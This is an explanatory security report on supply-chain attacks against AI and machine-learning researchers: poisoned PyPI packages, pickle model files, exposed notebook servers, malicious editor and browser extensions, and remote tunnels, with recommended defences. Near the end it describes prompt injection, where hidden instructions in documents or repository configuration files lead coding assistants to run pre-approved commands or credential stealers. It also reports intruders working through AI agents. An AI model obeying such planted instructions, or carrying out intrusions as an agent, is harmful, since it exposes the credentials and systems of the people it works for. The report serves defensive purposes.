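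The poisoned LiteLLM version 1.107.0 was on PyPI from 11:39 to about 13:20 UTC. The official container image had been safe in March because it used pinned versions, but this time the attacker also poisoned the images, including the one tagged "latest", and they stayed available until 14:20, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). The malware looked for cloud credentials, SSH keys, browser cookies and the login files of coding agents such as Codex and Claude.

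Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. Wiz connects this with "LLMjacking", in which criminals run AI models on a victim's account at the victim's expense. The upload happened at 4:39 a.m. San Francisco time and the tests had begun by about 9:10, so a researcher there whose overnight job had installed the package might have had her cloud key stolen and tested before she opened her laptop.

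### Microsoft's agent-framework in November 2026

Agent Framework is Microsoft's open-source toolkit for building AI agents. On 17 November 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions of its PyPI package, 1.26.1 at 20:35 UTC and 1.26.2 at 21:08. PyPI had quarantined the first before the second appeared, but this did not stop the attacker from publishing another. Both were gone by about 21:30.

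Nobody has publicly explained how the attacker obtained that ability. *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026) points out that version 1.26.1 had no matching release on GitHub and came only as a wheel, whereas Microsoft normally publishes a source distribution as well. This suggests that the attacker built the wheel elsewhere and uploaded it directly, as in LiteLLM's March case. Attackers had stolen the PyPI token for another Microsoft package, durabletask, earlier in the year, but Read has not linked the two incidents.

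The malware ran every time Python started and copied Hugging Face tokens, Git credentials and environment variables whose names suggested they held secrets. The framework kept working normally. On Microsoft's cloud, the malware also requested new access tokens. A cloud machine can have its own identity, and any program running on the machine can request tokens under that identity. StepSecurity could not confirm that any request succeeded. But replacing stored passwords does not cancel tokens already issued, so an affected team also has to review what the machine's identity is allowed to do.

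Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* describes automated builds as the most exposed, but also lists developers' laptops and cloud machines. Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder recommends installing from an internal mirror, using credentials that expire within an hour and blocking outbound connections to unapproved addresses. Blocking those connections would have stopped this malware from sending anything out, because it had only one address to send to.

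### Downloads and victims

News reports usually give the number of downloads as the measure of an attack. The figures for these three cases count different things.

| Compromise | Download figure | What the figure counts | A closer measure of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | More than 95 million a month | All versions | Stolen data linked to 2,488 corporate domains |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | About 49,000 | Version 1.107.0 on PyPI | No organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October |
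| agent-framework, November 2026 | About 190,000 a month | All versions | At most 50 deliveries of stolen data |

A monthly download total is a poor measure of the reach of an attack that lasted less than two hours. At its average rate of 41,000 downloads a week, agent-framework would have been downloaded only about 220 times in the 55 minutes from the first upload to the final removal, and some of those downloads would have been of older versions.

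Wiz's count of about 49,000 for LiteLLM is better because it covers only the malicious version, but it still counts downloads rather than people. Automated build systems often start each job on an empty machine and download every package again, so one team can produce hundreds of downloads in a day. Security companies and mirrors also download new releases, often without running them. According to *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026), the March attack may have exposed hundreds of thousands of build pipelines, but these belonged to roughly 2,500 organisations.

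Download counts probably overstate the number of victims in most cases, but they can also understate it. An internal mirror may download a package once and pass it on to a hundred researchers, and the October figure leaves out the poisoned container images.

The October figure also gives a rough idea of how much pinning versions helps. LiteLLM had about 23 million downloads a week, which would be around 230,000 in the time that 1.107.0 was on PyPI. If that morning was typical, only about a fifth of the downloads were of the malicious version, presumably in large part because projects had pinned other versions.

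The agent-framework malware sent its data to a free account on a public web service, and Wiz found that the account had captured at most 50 requests. The number of affected machines may be lower, because the malware ran whenever Python started and one machine could send several requests. But a single request could contain working credentials for a lab's cloud account.

### Model files that run code

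A trained model consists mostly of large arrays of numbers, which can be stored without any executable code. Many models can nevertheless run code when loaded if they are saved with pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding any kind of object, including one that tells Python to import a named function and call it with given arguments. An attacker can name a function that runs system commands. Python calls it during loading, before the researcher can inspect the loaded model and decide whether to trust it.

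PyTorch's traditional checkpoint files contain a pickle. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, PyTorch by default permits only a short list of harmless functions when it loads one. Older versions had the same restriction as an option, but a vulnerability, CVE-2025-32434, allowed a malicious file to get around it. Many older checkpoints contain objects besides weights, such as training settings, and fail to load under the restriction. The researcher then sees an error message with instructions for turning the restriction off. If she does so for a stranger's file, malicious code in the file can run on her machine.

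Hugging Face's Safetensors format avoids the problem because its files contain no instructions for the loader to run. Each file begins with a header that lists every array's name, number type, shape and position. The rest is raw numbers, which the loader copies into memory. A bug in the loader could still be exploitable, but Trail of Bits, a security company, audited the library in 2023 and found no flaw that would let a file run arbitrary code.

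*PickleBall* (Kellas et al., 2025) found that 44.9% of popular models on Hugging Face still used pickle. About 15% of those could not be loaded under a restrictive policy like PyTorch's.

Safetensors also protects only the weights. A model with a new architecture needs Python code that defines how to compute with them, and its developers often put this code in the same repository. If the researcher sets trust_remote_code, Hugging Face's Transformers library downloads and runs that code, even if the weights are in safetensors format. The code can also change after she has read it, because the library fetches the current version unless she names a commit. If she names one, a thief who later steals the model developer's token cannot change the code she runs.

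### How much hub scanners catch

Hugging Face scans uploaded files and shows a warning next to suspicious ones. One of its tools, the open-source PickleScan, checks the functions a pickle would call against a list of dangerous ones. It can miss dangerous functions that aren't on the list, and the list is hard to complete because Python's libraries contain so many functions.

In *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025), Liu and colleagues tested how well scanners detect malicious pickle files. They found 22 routes by which five machine-learning frameworks load pickle data, and existing scanners missed 19 of them entirely. They also found 133 functions that an attacker could misuse, and the best scanner missed 89% of these. The researchers were looking for gaps, so the scanner would probably do better on the malicious models that ordinary criminals upload, and the result matters more for a lab that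 expects a capable attacker.

Scans of model files can miss malicious code. In February 2025, ReversingLabs reported two models on Hugging Face that contained malicious code but carried no warning. Later that year, the security company JFrog disclosed three flaws in PickleScan, since fixed, each of which could make a malicious model look clean. A scan of model files would also have missed the fake Privacy Filter's start script.

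Scanners also raise many alarms. By April 2025, the security company Protect AI had scanned 4.47 million versions of models on Hugging Face and reported 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. "Suspicious" includes unusual but harmless code, and researchers who see several such warnings on models that work may stop reading them.

PickleBall, a tool by Kellas and colleagues, analyzes a machine-learning library's source code to determine which functions its genuine models need, and blocks all others during loading. It rejected every malicious model in their test set and loaded 79.8% of the harmless ones. Some researchers would presumably go back to the ordinary loader when a harmless model failed to load.

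A lab can avoid most of this risk by choosing the safetensors version of a model when available. If there is only a pickle, even one that has passed a scan, someone should convert it once in a container with no credentials or network access, then share the converted file with colleagues.

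## Exposed and shared notebook servers

A notebook server runs whatever code a researcher's notebook page sends, so an intruder who can open the page can run code on the server without deceiving the researcher or planting a malicious package.

### From the browser page to the kernel

When a researcher runs code in a notebook, the browser sends it to the notebook server over a WebSocket, a persistent two-way connection. The server passes the code to a kernel, a process that executes it and returns the result. *Jupyter as Common Technology Platform for Interactive HPC Services* (2018) explains that a kernel crash doesn't bring down the page, because the kernel is a separate process. This separation doesn't protect her files from intruders, though, because the server and the kernel normally both run under her account.

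Jupyter's page also includes a file browser and a terminal. Anyone who can use the page therefore has a command shell with the researcher's rights, and can read her SSH keys and the API tokens in her environment variables. Jupyter's documentation advises treating access to a kernel or terminal as equivalent to every other permission. Jupyter can restrict what a logged-in user may do, but this feature is off by default.

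The server generates its access token when it starts and prints a web address containing the token to the terminal. When the researcher opens that address, the server checks the token and gives her browser a cookie, so she doesn't need the token again in that browser. She can instead set a password, which the server stores only as a hash.

### How the protection fails

A researcher can turn off authentication by setting both the token and the password to empty strings. Jupyter recommends against this unless something else checks logins. People presumably do it for convenience, since a restart produces a new token and breaks bookmarks that contain the old one. Setting a password avoids this problem because it stays the same after a restart.

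By default, a Jupyter server also listens only on localhost, an address that other machines can't reach, as Packt's *Jupyter Cookbook* notes. This is inconvenient when the server runs on a remote GPU machine and the browser on a laptop, so researchers sometimes make the server listen on every network interface. If the machine has a public address, the token is then the only thing preventing anyone on the internet from opening a shell on it.

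An SSH tunnel makes that change unnecessary because it forwards a port on the laptop to localhost on the GPU machine. *The SDSC Satellite Reverse Proxy Service for Launching Secure Jupyter Notebooks* (Thomas, Kandes and colleagues, 2025) describes the drawbacks of tunnels for users at the San Diego Supercomputer Center. Some firewalls cut connections that have been idle for a minute or two, and users have to find the right port and sometimes set up a second tunnel through another machine.

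Public tunnel services and reverse proxies are riskier because they forward requests from a public address to localhost, which can expose a server to the internet even if it listens only locally. By default, a Jupyter server on localhost rejects requests whose Host header (the site name the browser asked for) isn't local, which blocks a simple tunnel. Disabling this check to get a tunnel working removes the protection, as does a proxy that rewrites the header.

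Tokens also leak because anyone who copies the notebook's web address copies the token in it. The address can end up in a screenshot, a chat message or a batch job's log on a shared disk. Thomas and colleagues found that users were careless with the address and launched notebooks over unencrypted HTTP, which lets an eavesdropper on the network steal it. By default, Jupyter generates a new token at every start, so a leaked token stops working after a restart unless the researcher has set a permanent one in her configuration. An eavesdropper can still steal the new token unless the connection uses HTTPS or an SSH tunnel.

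A malicious notebook file can attack a well-configured server from inside the browser. Notebook files store outputs as well as code, and an output can contain JavaScript that could send commands to the researcher's kernel if it ran when she opened the file. Jupyter therefore doesn't run JavaScript from outputs that she didn't produce herself, and it recognises her own notebooks by a signature made with a secret key. She can override this by marking a file as trusted. Even in an untrusted notebook, the code in a cell can do anything once she runs it.

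Attackers can also use software flaws to get around this safeguard. OSV's *CVE-2026-44727* (2026), a vulnerability database entry, describes a critical flaw in Jupyter Server's feature for displaying notebooks as web pages. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-366*, an attacker could steal the token of a victim who viewed a malicious notebook this way and run code in her kernel. Version 2.20 fixes the flaw. A 2024 flaw in JupyterLab, Jupyter's newer interface, allowed a similar attack when someone opened a notebook. According to *Exploring the Jupyter Ecosystem* (2025), such problems arise because Jupyter's developers designed it for one person on one machine, and it now faces the usual flaws of web applications. Updates fix these flaws, but Sonar's *More than just data* warns that the separate JupyterLab Desktop program no longer receives them.

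Add-ons can give attackers other ways in. Jupyter MCP Server, a Datalayer tool that lets AI assistants work in notebooks, required a token on its main route. Pluto Security found that two management routes added later lacked this check, and that one of them let an attacker on the machine connect the tool to a notebook server of the attacker's choosing. Datalayer's documentation now describes extra checks on those routes.

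### Shared hubs

JupyterHub lets many people use notebooks through one login service. After a user logs in, the hub starts a personal notebook server and forwards the user's browser traffic to it. *Delivering Science as a Service* (2026) describes such a system at NERSC, an American supercomputing centre, where users log in through a web page instead of SSH and work in containers that the system prepares.

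An intruder who controls the hub may be able to start servers as any user, while a stolen personal token gives access to only one account. Thomas and colleagues report that their centre forbids running a hub as root on a login node, because the node serves thousands of accounts.

The separation between users depends on where their kernels run. The table assumes that an intruder already controls one user's notebook.

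| What the intruder tries to reach | Users share a host | Each user has a container |
|---|---|---|
| Another user's local files | File permissions decide | Invisible unless the hub mounts them |
| Another user's processes | Usually visible, including any token typed on the command line | Invisible by default |
| Another user's server on localhost | Reachable, so only its token protects it | Separate localhost, but traffic between containers may need blocking |
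| Shared home or project disks | File permissions decide | Depends on which folders the hub mounts |
| The machine's cloud identity | Usually available | Often available unless the hub blocks it |
| The operating system's kernel | Shared | Shared |

A shared disk can weaken the separation between users' containers. In many hub images, every user has the same numeric user ID. If the hub also mounts everyone's home directories into every container, file permissions don't stop one user from reading another's files, so an intruder in one container can read everyone's keys. The hub should mount only the user's own directory in each container. If every container holds the same cloud credential, an intruder in any of them can access everything that credential allows. Giving each user a separate credential with narrow permissions limits the damage to that user's data.

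Some centres also secure the connection to each notebook. San Diego's proxy gives every notebook an HTTPS address on its own subdomain, so the browser doesn't send one notebook's cookies to another. The proxy connects only to machines on the cluster's internal network. Its designers wanted the secure option to be the easy one, because they had found that users asked to secure notebooks by hand "will do the easy insecure thing they've always done". *HPC with Enhanced User Separation* (2024) describes a portal at MIT Lincoln Laboratory that checks the user's login and applies rules about which connections the user may make.

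### How many servers are exposed

Most notebook servers visible from the internet seem to require a login. Dark Reading's *Data Scientists, Watch Out* cites an older scan with the search engine Shodan that found about 10,000 Jupyter Notebook servers, with less than 1% of them, which would be fewer than 100, configured for open access. The scan would have missed servers that are open only inside a university's network, and it couldn't have detected leaked login tokens.

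Bitsight's *Project Jupyter Jupyterhub Global Footprint* lists about 7,500 observations of JupyterHub as of August 2026, a fifth of them in education. A hub normally shows strangers only a login page, so this number doesn't measure open access. About 4,500 of the observations are more worrying because they match a known vulnerability, CVE-2026-33709, although Bitsight probably infers this from version numbers rather than testing each server. Bitsight's *Project Jupyter Jupyterlab Global Footprint* lists only 61 JupyterLab servers. The gap between 61 and Shodan's 10,000 is probably due more to how the two scanners recognise Jupyter than to any fall in exposure.

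Honeypots, decoy servers that record attacks, show how quickly strangers find an exposed service. For eight weeks between May and July 2026, the *InferD* project ran a honeypot that imitated servers for running AI models. *InferD* (2026) reports that the first probes arrived within hours, though many sources sent only one request. *OllamaDrama* (2026) recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 addresses over 84 days, using four decoys that imitated servers running Ollama, a program that runs language models locally. Neither project imitated notebook servers. Much of *InferD*'s traffic also came from services that scan the whole internet, so these numbers indicate how much attention exposed servers receive more than how often they are attacked.

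### What intruders do with notebook servers

Most reported intruders before 2026 wanted the machine's computing power or network connection. Help Net Security's *Jupyter Notebooks targeted by cryptojackers* describes how researchers at Cado Security saw an attacker open Jupyter's built-in terminal and download a script in 2023. The attacker mined cryptocurrency and, according to Dark Reading's *Jupyter Notebook Ripe for Cloud Credential Theft, Researchers Warn*, also targeted cloud accounts. In *Exposed Jupyter Notebooks Targeted to Deliver Cryptominer*, Gould (2025) describes another mining campaign that the same team caught with a honeypot. It targeted both Windows and Linux.

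Paganini (2024) reports in *Unsecured JupyterLab and Jupyter Notebooks servers abused for illegal streaming* that intruders used open notebook servers to redistribute live sports broadcasts. Aqua Security left a notebook honeypot without authentication and watched an attacker deploy ransomware on it.

In *Jupyter Notebook Attacks Taxonomy*, Cao (2024) classifies attacks on Jupyter notebooks for the supercomputing community. The main categories are ransomware, data exfiltration, security misconfiguration and cryptocurrency mining. Misconfiguration lets an intruder in, and the others are what the intruder does afterwards, so one incident can belong to several categories. Cao drew on publicly documented threats and also reproduced a token-based attack. He calls the list incomplete and preliminary, and he doesn't count how often each type occurs. *A Systematic Literature Review of Software Engineering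 Research on Jupyter Notebook* (2025) cites the taxonomy alongside proposals for defending notebooks. The most detailed newer evidence comes from honeypots running marimo, an alternative to Jupyter.

Marimo's terminal lacked the login check that protected its other WebSocket connections, so anyone who could reach the server could get a shell. Its developers fixed this in version 0.23.0 and published an advisory on 8 April 2026. The security company Sysdig set up vulnerable decoys within hours. Sysdig's *Marimo OSS Python Notebook RCE* (2026) reports that the first attack came 9 hours and 41 minutes after the advisory, although nobody had published attack code. In a session of under three minutes, the intruder took planted Amazon keys from a settings file and looked for SSH keys, but didn't install a cryptocurrency miner. Another 125 IP addresses probed the decoys during the first 12 hours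 without exploiting the flaw.

Clark (2026), in *CVE-2026-39987 update*, counted 662 exploit events from about a dozen sources between 11 and 14 April. One source produced 195 of them, so the total is a poor guide to the number of attackers. The attackers most often searched environment variables for secrets, and one search included the names of OpenAI and Anthropic. One intruder used a stolen password to copy the contents of a Redis database, a fast data store that applications often use for sessions. Another installed malware from a Hugging Face page whose name resembled "VS Code".

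Later intruders used the notebook to reach other machines. On 10 May, an attacker working through an AI agent stole two cloud credentials from a marimo server and used them to fetch an SSH key from Amazon's store for secrets. The attacker then used the key to log in to a bastion, a server that controls access to an internal network. Sysdig reports that the attacker copied an internal database from there in less than two minutes.

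Infosecurity Magazine's *Human Attacker Hits Machine-Speed Exploitation of Marimo RCE* describes a case that Sysdig published in September. A human attacker spent about four hours building tools, then went from the notebook to the bastion in eight seconds. Sysdig recommends restricting a notebook's cloud credentials so that they can't read the bastion's key, which would have blocked this route to the bastion even with the notebook compromised.

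A container doesn't necessarily confine an intruder who has broken into a notebook server. Clark's *Agentic threat actor hits the orchestration plane* describes an AI-driven attack on 29 May in which the attacker escaped a marimo container through its Docker socket, a channel for sending commands to the host's container software, and then reached Kubernetes credentials. Notebook containers rarely need that socket, so a hub can usually run them without it.

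### Evidence that intruders reached AI developers

Clark argues that attackers are targeting AI infrastructure specifically and describes the malware's targets as AI developers' workstations. The malware's names suggest that its author wanted it to blend in on developers' machines. But Sysdig recorded these attacks on its own decoys in the cloud, and attackers may have chosen marimo simply because its flaw was new and easy to exploit. Criminals who want to run models at someone else's expense would also have reason to search for OpenAI and Anthropic keys.

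The American cybersecurity agency CISA lists the marimo flaw as a known exploited vulnerability, but the listing doesn't show that any victim was an AI lab. The honeypots are good evidence that strangers will find an open notebook and take its keys, but weak evidence that anyone has used one to enter an AI company. An intruder wouldn't need to be targeting an AI company from the start. Clark thinks some of the attackers were collecting credentials to resell or use later, and a buyer could recognise a lab's cluster key even if the thief hadn't.

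## Editor extensions, browser extensions and remote-development tunnels

An editor extension runs on the researcher's machine with the researcher's permissions, so an attacker who controls the extension doesn't need an exposed server or a stolen login. Researchers install extensions for Python, notebooks, remote machines and AI assistants, and most of these update automatically.

### What an editor extension can do

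VS Code has no permission system for extensions like the one phones use to control apps' access to the camera or contacts. As SmarterMSP points out, it has no sandbox for them either. An extension meant only to colour brackets can therefore also read SSH keys, start programs and send data out.

Extensions can run as soon as the editor starts, before the researcher clicks on anything. In January 2026, an attacker published a fake VS Code extension for Moltbot, a popular AI assistant that had no genuine extension. Each time the editor started, the fake extension contacted the attacker's server and installed ScreenConnect, a legitimate remote-desktop program, which gave the attacker lasting access to the machine (The Hacker News, *Fake Moltbot AI Coding Assistant on VS Code Marketplace Drops Malware*, 2026).

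VS Code also installs extension updates automatically by default. It asks for confirmation when someone first installs an extension from an unfamiliar publisher, but not when that publisher releases an update. A researcher who checked an extension before installing it can therefore later receive a malicious version from the publisher, or from someone who has stolen the publisher's token. VS Code's Workspace Trust feature limits what the code in an unfamiliar folder can do, but a malicious extension can ignore those limits.

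Microsoft scans extensions before they appear in its marketplace, but Datadog Security Labs warns that some developers mistake this for thorough vetting. Microsoft later removed ten extensions that installed a cryptocurrency miner and had up to a million downloads between them.

A malicious extension can still work as advertised. In January 2026, the security company Koi reported on two AI coding assistants in Microsoft's marketplace, a campaign it named MaliciousCorgi. Both assistants completed code and explained errors, but they also sent a server in China the full contents of every file the user opened, and sent them again at every edit, according to The Hacker News. The server could also make an extension send up to 50 files from the open project.

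The two extensions had about 1.5 million installs, though one person may account for several. Users had little reason to suspect them, because the assistants worked and any cloud-based assistant sends code to a server. For a research lab, losing the files may matter more than losing a token, because the lab can revoke a token but can't make a leaked training method secret again.

### Where Cursor gets its extensions

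Cursor and Windsurf are AI code editors built on VS Code's open-source code. They can run most VS Code extensions, but Microsoft's terms restrict its marketplace to Microsoft's own products, so they rely on Open VSX, a registry run by the Eclipse Foundation. Cursor also serves extensions from its own cache, so an attacker can tamper with an extension at its publisher, at Open VSX or at Cursor.

Koi found that several of these editors had inherited Microsoft's list of recommended extensions, some of which didn't exist on Open VSX. Cybersecurity Help's *AI-powered VS Code forks expose developers to extension supply chain risks* explains that an attacker could have claimed the missing names there, and the editors would have recommended the attacker's extensions. This resembles dependency confusion between package indexes.

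In another case, a developer who used Cursor lost $500,000 in cryptocurrency to a fake extension for the programming language Solidity. The fake ranked fourth in Open VSX's search results and the genuine extension eighth, probably because the fake had been updated more recently, according to SC Media's *Fake Visual Studio Code extension for Cursor led to $500K theft*. After the fake was removed, the attacker published another copy under the name of the genuine extension's developer, but with the "l" replaced by a capital "I", which looks the same in Cursor's typeface.

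### From TanStack to GitHub's repositories

On 11 May 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, in an attack that also reached devices at OpenAI. Seventy-seven minutes later, a contributor to Nx, a tool for building large software projects, ran a routine install that downloaded one of the malicious versions. *Postmortem* (Hsu, 2026), Nx's own account, reconstructs what followed.

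The malware stole the contributor's token for GitHub's command-line tool, gh. Fifty seconds after the install began, the attacker was pushing a malicious commit with the stolen credentials. Over the next few days, the attacker deleted records of automated jobs from Nx's repositories. These deletions appeared in the audit log, but nobody was monitoring it.

On 18 May, the attacker used the contributor's identity to publish version 18.95.0 of Nx Console, an editor extension with more than 2.2 million installs. The release passed Microsoft's automated checks. The Hacker News reports that when a developer opened any project, the extension fetched a credential stealer from a hidden commit in Nx's official repository. The stealer looked for SSH keys, cloud and GitHub tokens, the Claude Code assistant's settings and, if the password manager 1Password was unlocked, its contents.

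Sources give either 11 or 18 minutes for the extension's time in Microsoft's marketplace. The 11-minute figure runs from 12:36 UTC, when a maintainer received a routine email about an unexpected release, to the extension's withdrawal at 12:47. The 18-minute figure, from OSV's *CVE-2026-48027* (2026), runs from the upload at 12:30 to 12:48 and better measures exposure. Open VSX sends no such email, and the extension stayed there for about 36 minutes. Early reports wrongly said that Open VSX was unaffected, which could have led Cursor users to skip the clean-up.

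The number of victims is uncertain. Microsoft counted 28 installs, but that may leave out automatic updates, which were probably the main way the malicious version spread. Nx's telemetry recorded about 6,000 activations, but each start of the extension counts as one, so a single machine can produce several.

One infected machine belonged to a GitHub employee. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Alert* (2026) says the attacker copied about 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories and names Nx Console 18.95.0 as the way in. The number came from the attacker. GitHub's statement, *Investigating unauthorized access to GitHub-owned repositories* (Wales, 2026), calls it "directionally consistent" with the company's findings, so it is more reliable as a guide to scale than as an exact count. GitHub believed that only its internal repositories had been copied. Tom's Hardware reports that TeamPCP,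 the group behind the March attack on LiteLLM, claimed responsibility and tried to sell the code.

Nx had safeguards that should have stopped the attack much earlier. The project in which the contributor ran the install had a seven-day release-age delay, but it also fixed its package manager, pnpm, at version 10.14. pnpm supports the delay only from version 10.16, and the older version ignored the setting without a warning. Hsu recommends an automatic check that fails when pnpm is too old. A lab that uses such a delay for Python packages should test it by trying to install a package published that day and confirming that the installer refuses it.

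Nx also advised its staff to keep the gh token in 1Password and release it only for individual commands, but nobody checked whether they did. Nx required a second person to approve releases of its main packages, but not of Nx Console. Hsu thinks any one of these safeguards would have stopped the attack.

Few machine-learning researchers have a use for Nx Console, but a lab's web developers might, and they often have accounts at the same code host as the researchers.

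### The tampered Claude Code extension

On 29 October 2026, Cursor's marketplace distributed a tampered copy of the extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. The copy was available for about 11 hours, from 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time, and Cursor estimates that it affected at most 5,000 users (Rojas, 2026, *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*). This case is more relevant to machine-learning researchers than the Nx Console case because many of them use a coding assistant, whatever programming language they write in.

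Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* traces the attack to an access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks, a company that runs AI models for other companies. The key gave access to a store of recorded coding-agent sessions, some of which contained unredacted credentials. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* (2026) reports that the attacker used these credentials to enter several of Cursor's internal tools and eventually obtained a credential that allowed changes to the marketplace cache.

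The attacker had replaced the files behind the genuine listing, so there was no false publisher name for users to notice. The security company Phorion at first reported finding the malicious version on Open VSX. According to TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato*, Cursor later investigated and found that neither Open VSX nor Anthropic's original extension had been compromised.

The malicious code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension. It added the attacker's public key to the user's authorized_keys file and opened an outbound SSH connection to the attacker's server. Firewalls usually allow outbound connections, and the attacker could then log in to the user's machine through this one. The malware retried the connection about once a minute and kept running after the user closed the editor. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* adds that the malware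 sent the names of up to 40 environment variables that looked like credentials, but not their values. The attacker could have used these names to choose which machines to log in to.

The backdoor failed on many machines because a planted key is useless unless the machine accepts SSH logins. Most laptops don't by default, and turning the service on requires administrator rights that the extension usually lacked. The attacker also made programming mistakes, which TecnoAndroid's *Claude Code, estensione falsa su Cursor installava backdoor SSH* (2026) explains. On macOS, the malware lacked the rights to check whether remote login was off, so it received an error instead of the word "Off" and skipped the next step. On Windows, it tried to run its commands through a Unix shell that Windows doesn't normally have.

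Neither mistake would protect a Linux GPU machine that a researcher already uses over SSH. Its SSH service is already running, so the planted key could work immediately.

Uninstalling the extension doesn't remove the key or the startup scripts. Cursor tells users to look in authorized_keys for an entry labelled "svc-telemetry", isolate the machine, consider rebuilding it, and use another computer to replace its credentials. Phorion also suggests searching the SSH logs for logins with that key from localhost, because the attacker's logins arrive through the tunnel and would appear to come from the machine itself.

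### What browser extensions can read

A browser extension has less access to the machine than an editor extension. Chrome keeps it inside the browser, so it can't normally open an SSH key file, and it must declare which sites and functions it needs. But many extensions request access to every site, which lets them read and change any page the researcher opens. They can then see her private repositories, her chat messages and her passwords as she types them. An extension that also has permission to read cookies can copy her login sessions.

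A browser extension with permission to access every site can also access pages on localhost. It could therefore control an open Jupyter page and run code in the kernel, which can read files that the browser blocks the extension from reading directly.

The best-documented hijacking involved Cyberhaven, a data-security company whose Chrome extension had about 400,000 users. On 24 December 2024, an employee followed a link in an email that appeared to come from Google's extension store. On a genuine Google page, he authorised a malicious application to manage the company's extensions. Google didn't ask for his second factor, and a passkey wouldn't have helped, since the page was real. The attacker then published a version of the extension that stole session cookies, and browsers installed it automatically over Christmas. The malicious version remained active for about a day.

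That attacker mainly wanted Facebook advertising accounts, so the case shows how the method works but is not evidence that attackers are interested in researchers. Other malicious extensions collect more broadly. Socket (2025) found two, with over 2,180 users, that sent all their users' web traffic through the attacker's servers. A separate browser profile for work, with only a few approved extensions, keeps a shopping or translation add-on from accessing the lab's logged-in sessions.

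### Remote-development tunnels

A VS Code tunnel lets a researcher at home edit code on a workstation at the lab, even when the lab's firewall blocks incoming connections. She starts the tunnel program on the workstation and approves it with her GitHub or Microsoft account. The workstation then keeps an outbound connection open to a relay that Microsoft operates. When she signs in to the same account from her laptop or a browser, the relay joins the two connections, and she can edit files and use a terminal on the workstation.

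An intruder can use the same arrangement, as the China-aligned group TA415 did in July and August 2025 when it impersonated a member of Congress and the U.S.-China Business Council. Its emails linked to a password-protected archive containing a Windows shortcut. Opening the shortcut started a script, which downloaded VS Code's command-line program from Microsoft and created a scheduled task that ran every two hours. Hipolito (2025) reports in *Chinese cyber group targets US policy bodies during trade talks* that the script also sent the attackers the verification code that GitHub requires to approve a tunnel. They could then enter the code themselves to connect the victim's machine to an account they controlled.

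Little about such a tunnel looks malicious, because the program is genuine Microsoft software and its encrypted traffic goes to Microsoft's servers. TA415 mostly targeted policy specialists, and a code editor might seem odd on their computers. On a research workstation, though, VS Code is probably already installed, and colleagues may use tunnels every day. Defenders can look for tunnels that were started by a script or scheduled task, or that belong to an account outside the organisation.

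### How a remote host can reach the laptop

Many researchers edit code on a GPU cluster through VS Code's Remote-SSH extension, which needs no relay. It installs a small server on the cluster and runs many other extensions there, while the editor window stays on the laptop. To the researcher, the laptop seems safely separate from the cluster.

The connection also lets the server program and the extensions on the cluster trigger commands in the editor, some of which act on the laptop. Microsoft warns on the extension's page that a compromised remote machine could use the connection to run code on the user's computer. An intruder who controls the researcher's cluster account, or anyone with administrator rights on a shared cluster, might therefore reach her laptop and the browser sessions on it.

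Running a text editor on the cluster over an ordinary SSH session avoids this route but gives up the features for which people chose VS Code. An editor that runs on the cluster and opens in a browser tab keeps most of those features, and the browser restricts what the page can do to the laptop, but the lab then has to protect another web service that can run code.

### What coding assistants add

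A coding assistant can run commands, and its settings may contain an API key and tokens for the code host, databases and other services it uses. The Nx Console stealer looked for Claude Code's settings, and The Hacker News describes five npm packages that tampered with Claude Code sessions to steal developers' credentials.

Coding assistants also give attackers new ways to run code. On 5 June 2026, an attacker used a stolen contributor account to add configuration files to Microsoft's durabletask repository. The files started a credential stealer when a developer opened the repository in Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor or VS Code, according to *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again* (Kurmi, 2026). A researcher who only wanted an assistant to explain the code could have had her credentials stolen without running the project. GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories in response to the attack.

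Even without such a file, an assistant may follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document or web page, an attack known as prompt injection. Most assistants ask for approval before running a command, but researchers who find the requests tiresome can approve whole classes of commands in advance. If a hidden instruction calls for one of those commands, the assistant can run it without asking.

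Session records are also a risk because researchers paste tokens and error logs into conversations. Credentials in such records helped the attacker get from the stolen Fireworks key to Cursor's internal tools. Labs can reduce these risks by running the assistant in a container without the researcher's home directory, giving it short-lived tokens for one project and choosing a setting that stops the provider from keeping sessions.

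VS Code can also share one GitHub login among several extensions. The security company Knostic found malicious extensions that used this login to plant a backdoor in the victim's GitHub account, which remained even after the extension was uninstalled and the token revoked. After an incident, responders therefore have to check the account itself for unfamiliar keys and authorised applications.

### Controls and their costs

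The table shows how three common controls would apply to the cases in which attackers used an editor or its tunnel, assuming that the lab enforces each control and that the allow list approves publishers rather than individual versions.

| Case | Allow list of publishers | One-week delay on new versions | Blocked tunnel domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nx Console | Fails, because the publisher was genuine | Stops it | No effect |
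| Claude Code extension | Fails, because the listing was genuine | Stops it | No effect, because it used its own SSH tunnel |
| MaliciousCorgi | Stops it unless a reviewer approves it | Fails, because it stayed online | No effect |
| False Moltbot extension | Stops it | Stops it, because Microsoft removed it within days | No effect, because it used ScreenConnect |
| TA415 | No effect | No effect | Stops the tunnel |

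VS Code lets an organisation restrict extensions by publisher, name or version. Approving single versions would also have blocked the poisoned updates, but somebody would have to review every release of every extension. Researchers want to try a new assistant the week it appears, and if approval takes a month, some of them will install it on a private laptop and copy the code there. The organisation could reduce the work by approving whole publishers on most machines and requiring approval of each version only on machines with access to model weights.

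Delaying updates requires less judgement. A one-day delay would have been enough for Nx Console and the Claude Code extension, provided that nobody updated by hand. Security fixes also arrive late, so the security team needs a way to release urgent ones early. Turning off automatic updates is weaker than a delay, because a researcher who clicks "update" at the wrong moment still gets the newest version.

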